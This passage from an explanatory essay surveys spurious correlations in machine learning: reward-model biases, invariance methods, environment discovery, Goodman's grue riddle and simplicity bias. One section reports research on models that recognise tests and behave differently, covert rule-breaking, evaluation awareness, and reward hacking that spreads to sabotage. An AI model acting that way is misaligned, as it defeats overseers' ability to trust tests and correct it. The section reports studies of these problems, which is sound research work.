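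If people chose answers with lists slightly more often in the training pairs, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers just because they contain lists. A language model trained on those scores is then rewarded for writing lists whether or not they help.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models for five such features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to create *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature, and asked three people to judge each pair. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs.

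To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original preference. Fine-tuning on the new pairs reduced average disagreement to 32.5% and cut the average gap between how often the models and people favoured the feature from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did.

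The training pairs make overcorrection likely, because they differ in more than the added feature. They compare a preferred answer with a worse one, and the answer with the feature always loses. The training loss, $-\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so the model can learn that the feature is bad instead of irrelevant. If the pair were labelled a tie, the loss would be

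$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1),$$

which is lowest when the two scores are equal.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of label. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers that question. It relies on the language model to identify the qualities that matter, but doesn't require a list of spurious features. The paper reports that the method improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, although another passage gives 4.5%. The largest gains were 13.2% on safety and 7.2%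 on reasoning.

Other studies also found that reward models rely on surface features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that a standard reward model's accuracy score fell by 11.4 on familiar test data and by 5.8 on unfamiliar data when the training data contained a spurious prefix. *DynaCF* (2026) proposes a way to find the training pairs where a reward model relies on such features. The method changes the formatting, length or tone of the preferred answer without changing its content, then measures how much that answer's lead over the rejected one changes.

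### Comparing answers from several perspectives

Lopez-Paz suggests looking for invariance after training, when the model answers a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning if available.
3. Ask it what stays the same across the answers, and keep only that.
4. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the result.

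Lopez-Paz's procedure varies the prompt to get answers from several perspectives, then looks for what the answers share. For a list of symptoms, the perspectives could be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, the model should decline to answer. With too many perspectives, the answers may share only something trivial. An existing technique called self-consistency instead samples many answers to the same prompt and takes a majority vote.

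The procedure is a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with it. He thinks it might succeed where IRM struggled because a language model can show its reasoning. A classifier only outputs "waterbird", but a language model might write that it can't identify the bird and is guessing from the water in the background. This helps only if the written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. If a model relied on the water but wrote about the beak each time, the procedure would find agreement about beaks and miss the shortcut.

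Answers from a single model aren't independent evidence either. A model that had learned that Berlin is the capital of France might say so from every perspective. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that catching errors shared by the whole training corpus would take other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, tested a related method for cases where the user already knows the shortcut. A second model rewrites the text once for each value $s$ of the shortcut, such as each gender in a biography. If $M(x_s)$ is the original model's prediction for one version, the final prediction is the weighted average

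$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(x_s).$$

Suppose a model must tell nurses from surgeons. The two are equally common in the training data, and "she" appears in 80% of the nurses' biographies and 20% of the surgeons'. If the rest of a biography makes "nurse" 90% likely, a model that has learned the correlation predicts "nurse" with 97% probability when the text uses "she" and 69% when it uses "he". Averaging the two predictions with equal weights gives 83% whichever pronoun the text uses, so the pronoun no longer matters, but 83% is lower than the correct 90%. Getting 90% requires weights of 0.74 for "she" and 0.26 for "he", which are the pronouns' shares among training texts that are otherwise the same.

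Matton and colleagues point out that the trained model and unlabelled test data do not, in general, identify these weights. They prove that any fixed weights still rank the texts correctly if the rewriting changes only the shortcut and the original model has learned the training distribution exactly. On two text classification benchmarks and six language models, a version that chooses between estimated and equal weights did better than other test-time methods. In many cases it performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data without the correlation.

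### Models that recognise their environment

In-context learning works because a model can infer which environment it is in. The same ability would let a model behave well in training and tests but differently elsewhere. The training objectives described so far would not penalise such a model, because it would have low error and low regret in every training environment and would respond consistently to every pair of training prompts. Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor, which ignored spurious features only near its training data, had the same structure, but they proved only that such a predictor exists.

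Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). In tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They also found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. They identified awareness from the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal every case.

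Behaviour can also differ between settings without any sign that a model recognises a test. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied models that had learned to *reward hack* in programming environments, meaning that they earned reward without doing the intended task. The models also began to misbehave in other ways, such as attempting sabotage. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, they behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of only answering. More diverse safety training was one of the remedies that worked. This supports the case for broad training data, but the models had already learned from a very broad corpus, and the breadth that helped was in the safety training.

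## What must be assumed before environments can settle anything?

In his 1950s book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a riddle about learning from examples. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman invented the word *grue* for things that are either green and examined before some future time $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after $t$.

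The same construction works for environments. Let $f$ be the intended rule and $g$ any other rule. Define a third rule that agrees with $f$ on every input in the training data and with $g$ on all other inputs. This rule makes the same predictions as $f$ in every training environment, so it has the same error and passes every test of invariance that $f$ passes. Data from a new environment may rule it out, but not a similar rule that differs from $f$ only outside the enlarged data. So as long as some inputs remain unseen, no finite set of environments leaves $f$ as the only rule that fits.

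This argument concerns which rules fit the data, not which rule training finds. The same is true of Rosenfeld and colleagues' result about a predictor that reverts to spurious features outside its training environments. Some of the rules that fit may be more plausible than others, but the argument shows that choosing between them requires something other than the data, such as knowledge about the world or a tendency of the training procedure.

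Rules like this don't have to be contrived. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of Newtonian physics, which makes successful predictions in some domains only because it nearly matches relativity there. A moving clock runs at half speed at 87% of the speed of light, but at the speed of an airliner it runs slow by less than one part in a trillion, so experiments at everyday speeds could have continued for centuries without revealing the difference.

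### Invariant under which changes?

A rule that recognises cows by their outline may work against any background but fail on pictures taken from directly above. James Woodward writes in *Making Things Happen* (2003), which Lopez-Paz quotes, that to call a relation invariant is to say "something incomplete" until one specifies which changes it is invariant under. For Woodward, a generalisation describes a causal relationship if it holds at least approximately under some interventions.

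Nozick's *Invariances* (2001) defines an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. The length of an object doesn't qualify, because it depends on how the observer is moving. The space-time interval, which combines distance and time, is the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. Before relativity, physicists considered a narrower set of transformations and so treated length as invariant. Nozick accepts that his definition needs a list of admissible transformations, and that nobody can know the list in advance. In his account, scientists revise the list together with their theories and their view of what is objective as they discover new facts.

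Federica Russo reached a similar conclusion about the social sciences in *What Invariance Is and How to Test for It* (2014). Researchers who can't run experiments divide a population into groups and test whether a relationship holds in all of them. Russo writes that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing the groups. A link between education and income might be the same in every country but differ between decades, and researchers who compared only countries would conclude that it was invariant.

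Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) describe a paradox in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*. Finding out which correlations are spurious requires suitable environments, but choosing them requires knowing which correlations are spurious.

### Can a program find the environments itself?

If a data set mixes several environments, a program might be able to separate them again. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone don't contain enough information for this. Their example is Colored MNIST with the two training environments pooled. Shape then agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. Two different processes produce exactly these data:

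| Process | Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is invariant | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Colour is invariant | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

Someone who knows which environment each picture came from can tell the two processes apart, but the pooled data alone can't distinguish them, because each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency under both. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for any pooled distribution of this kind, there is another process that generates it with different invariant features.

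They built both versions and tested networks in environments where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Suppose that a network follows shape in a fraction $q$ of the cases where shape and colour disagree. Its test accuracy should be $0.10 + 0.65q$ if shape is invariant and $0.85 - 0.75q$ if colour is, so no value of $q$ does well in both. The results were:

| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
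|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The two methods without environment labels fit the formula closely. Given their scores in the first version, the formula predicts scores of 80% and 19% in the second.

The method in the middle row comes from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. It has three steps:

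1. Train a reference model on the pooled data in the ordinary way.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the examples into two environments so that the model violates IRM's condition as badly as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with an invariance method.

If the reference model uses only colour, the worst division puts the examples where colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour is then right 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second, a much sharper contrast than the original 80% and 90%. Shape is right 75% of the time in both. In Creager and colleagues' experiment, the new model scored 68.4% on the test, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments.

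The method does harm if the reference model already relies on the right feature. Suppose label noise is only 5%, so shape is right 95% of the time and colour 85%. Ordinary training learns shape, and step 2 divides the examples by whether shape agrees with the label. Colour is then right 85% of the time in both environments, so the invariance method keeps colour and discards shape. Creager and colleagues found that their method failed when label noise was below 10%, where ordinary training did well. It worked at every noise level when they used a reference model built to use only colour. The method therefore assumes that ordinary training has already learned the spurious feature.

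This assumption doesn't have to hold perfectly. On Waterbirds, where the reference model used both the bird and the background, training with inferred environments raised accuracy in the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%. Worst-case training with the true groups reached 84.6%.

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that such methods work only if the reference model stops training at the right moment, and that finding this moment requires validation data with known environments. Their method, XRM, trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When a network misclassifies an example from the other half, XRM may replace the example's label with the mistaken prediction. With two classes and a confidence of $p$, it does so with probability $2p - 1$, which is 90% for a mistake made with 95% confidence. This pushes both networks further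 towards any shortcut they have started to learn. After training, the examples that either network gets wrong, judged by their original labels, form one environment and the rest form the other.

Pezeshki and colleagues then applied worst-case training to these environments. Across seven data sets, accuracy in the worst group averaged 78.1%, compared with 70.1% for environments that people had labelled. The whole lead comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six data sets, XRM roughly matches human labels, averaging 79.5% compared with 80.1%. Both are well above the 70.3% for the same training without environment labels.

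XRM assumes that networks learn the spurious feature first. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with four versions of Colored MNIST. When shape was invariant, XRM with worst-case training scored 71% and 82%, close to the best possible 75% and 85%. When colour was invariant, it scored only 40% and 57%, while ordinary training reached the maximum. Even those low scores are hard to explain, because each shape-invariant version has the same pooled data as one of the colour-invariant versions, so the same procedure should produce the same network for both. By the formula above, a network that scores 71% on one should score about 15% on the other, but XRM scored 57%. Something besides the pooled data, perhaps the tuning, must have differed between the experiments.

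### Adding information

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to record another variable $Z$ with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method learns to divide the examples according to $Z$ so that the invariance penalty is as large as possible, and trains the predictor to reduce the same penalty. It can identify the invariant features if $Z$ meets two conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, no division based on $Z$ provides further information about the label.
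- For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ changes its relationship with the label.

Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient and that the method fails if either is false. The label can't serve as $Z$, for the same reason that invariant causal prediction can't split the data by its target. Choosing an environment freely for each example, as Creager and colleagues do, breaks the first condition too.

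The choice of $Z$ mattered on real data. Lin and colleagues trained models to identify land cover types from satellite data outside Africa and tested them in Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, while their method scored 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate. They attribute the lower score with climate to the information it carries about land cover. Nobody can check the first condition directly without knowing the invariant features, so choosing $Z$ requires some knowledge of how the data arose.

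Matymov and colleagues generate new environments instead of relying on a fixed set. Their method learns how often to apply each of a range of transformations, such as rotating a picture, to the training data. But a person still chooses the range. For losses between 0 and 1, their theorem allows a new mixture of transformations to raise the bound on average loss by up to $\sqrt{\rho/2}$, where $\rho$ measures how far that mixture is from the learned one. At $\rho = 2$, this increase equals the largest possible loss. If the new mixture includes a transformation that the learned one never applies, $\rho$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

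### The causal hierarchy

The two versions of Colored MNIST illustrate a general limit on observational data. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues follow Judea Pearl in distinguishing three levels of question: what we observe, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every structural model, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next.

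Each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in the pooled digits whichever feature is invariant. Recolouring a digit before it gets its label would change the chance of each label if colour is a cause of the label, but not if shape is the only cause. We can't learn from observation alone which would happen.

Even experiments leave some questions open. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% both with and without a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. If these two kinds of patient are equally common everywhere, trials in any number of hospitals will give the same result in both cases. But a patient who recovered with the drug would also have recovered without it in the first case, and would have stayed ill in the second.

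The theorem means that causal questions can be answered only with assumptions as well as data, such as a graph of which variables affect which. Data from several environments can replace some of these assumptions if the environments differ because of interventions, but treating the differences as interventions is also an assumption.

### Are the assumptions reasonable?

Defenders of causal methods can reply that such assumptions are often plausible and that data can contradict them. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, which contradicts the assumption that colour is invariant. Invariant causal prediction also has a partial check, because it often returns no predictors when the equation for the target changes between environments.

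Invariance tests cover only changes that have already happened. They can't show that the process producing the label will stay the same after the next change, which is Haavelmo's distinction between autonomy and persistence. A doctor may have good reason to believe that a new scanner won't alter how a disease affects the lungs, but that belief comes from medicine, not from comparing scans. With enough such knowledge, the methods can draw conclusions that pooled data would not support. This is a good reason to use them, but the sceptic is right that the environments alone are not enough.

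A different assumption avoids causal structure altogether. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, assume that the training environments and future environments are independent draws from the same distribution of environments. A rule that often fails in new environments would then probably have failed in some of the training ones. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the average loss in unseen environments is at most

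$$\text{training loss} + 2\mathcal R_{mn} + 2\mathcal R_n + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of environments, $m$ is the number of examples in each, and the two $\mathcal R$ terms measure how easily the available models could fit random patterns. With $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone is 1.29 for 10 environments, so the bound is uninformative. That term falls to 0.41 for 100 environments and 0.13 for 1,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that causal methods can give stronger guarantees, but only when those methods' structural assumptions hold.

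Their bound also doesn't rule out failure in a rare environment. It is useful only if the set of available models is limited, because a set flexible enough to include every grue-like rule would make the $\mathcal R$ terms large. The guarantee therefore depends partly on a preference for simple models.

### Does training favour the right rule?

"All emeralds are grue" looks more complicated than "all emeralds are green" because the definition of "grue" mentions a time. Goodman answered that this depends on the language. He defined *bleen* as the reverse of grue: it applies to blue things examined before $t$ and to green things not examined before $t$. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention a time to define "green".

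A neural network's inputs, design and training procedure take the place of the language, and experiments can show which rules they make easy to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A single threshold is one piece, and a boundary between two classes that alternate in five bands along a line needs four.

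Researchers trained networks on data in which a single simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones together had no effect on its predictions. This was still true with 249 complex features and one simple one. Similarly, when the data were pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck, the networks used only the digit, even though one of the network designs tested could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time without the digit.

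Networks can prefer a simple feature even when it predicts less well. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave networks a simple feature that could be right only 95% of the time and complex features that were each always right. The networks relied exclusively on the simple feature and scored about 95%, even though they had enough data to reach 100% without it.

These results show that a preference for simplicity can select the wrong rule, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial data, where it is easier to say what a feature is. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. In the versions of Colored MNIST where colour is invariant,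 the preference for simplicity selects the right rule, because ordinary training learns colour.

A preference for simplicity may well protect against contrived rules such as Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor. But it can also lead a network to rely on a green background instead of the shape of a cow, because the background may be easier to detect. XRM even uses this preference to find the spurious feature.

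### Keeping several rules

If the data can't determine which rule is right, a developer could keep several that fit and let the system act only where they agree. If the intended rule is one of them, the system never contradicts it. In the cow example, rules based on shape and on background agree about cows on grass but disagree about a cow on a beach, so the system would ask for help with the beach image.

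Goodman's riddle limits this approach, because for any new input there are rules that fit the training data but give different answers. A system that kept every such rule would never act on anything new, because these rules would always disagree. The developer has to exclude most of them, and choosing which ones requires the same kind of assumption as before.

Keeping too few rules is also a risk. Shah and colleagues trained networks independently and combined their predictions, but the combination still ignored every complex feature. If all the networks use the background, they will give the same confident prediction for the cow on the beach. Agreement between models that differ only in their random seeds is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the intended rule.

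*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) deals with this by training several predictors that all fit the labelled data but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled examples from the new conditions. It then uses a few labels from those conditions to choose one. If one predictor uses the bird and another the background, a label for a single waterbird over land can show which to keep. According to the paper, the method performs substantially better than the alternatives on highly underspecified data and discovers meaningful complementary features by itself. But it needs examples from the new conditions, so it can't settle in advance what the system should do there.

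Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the training data of Colored MNIST, the shape and colour rules agree on 67.5% of pictures and are right on 94% of those. In the reversed environment, they agree on 30% of pictures and are right on only a quarter of those. The system would still be following the shape rule, as intended. But because the labels are noisy and colour now usually predicts the wrong label, the two rules agree mostly on pictures where shape is wrong too.
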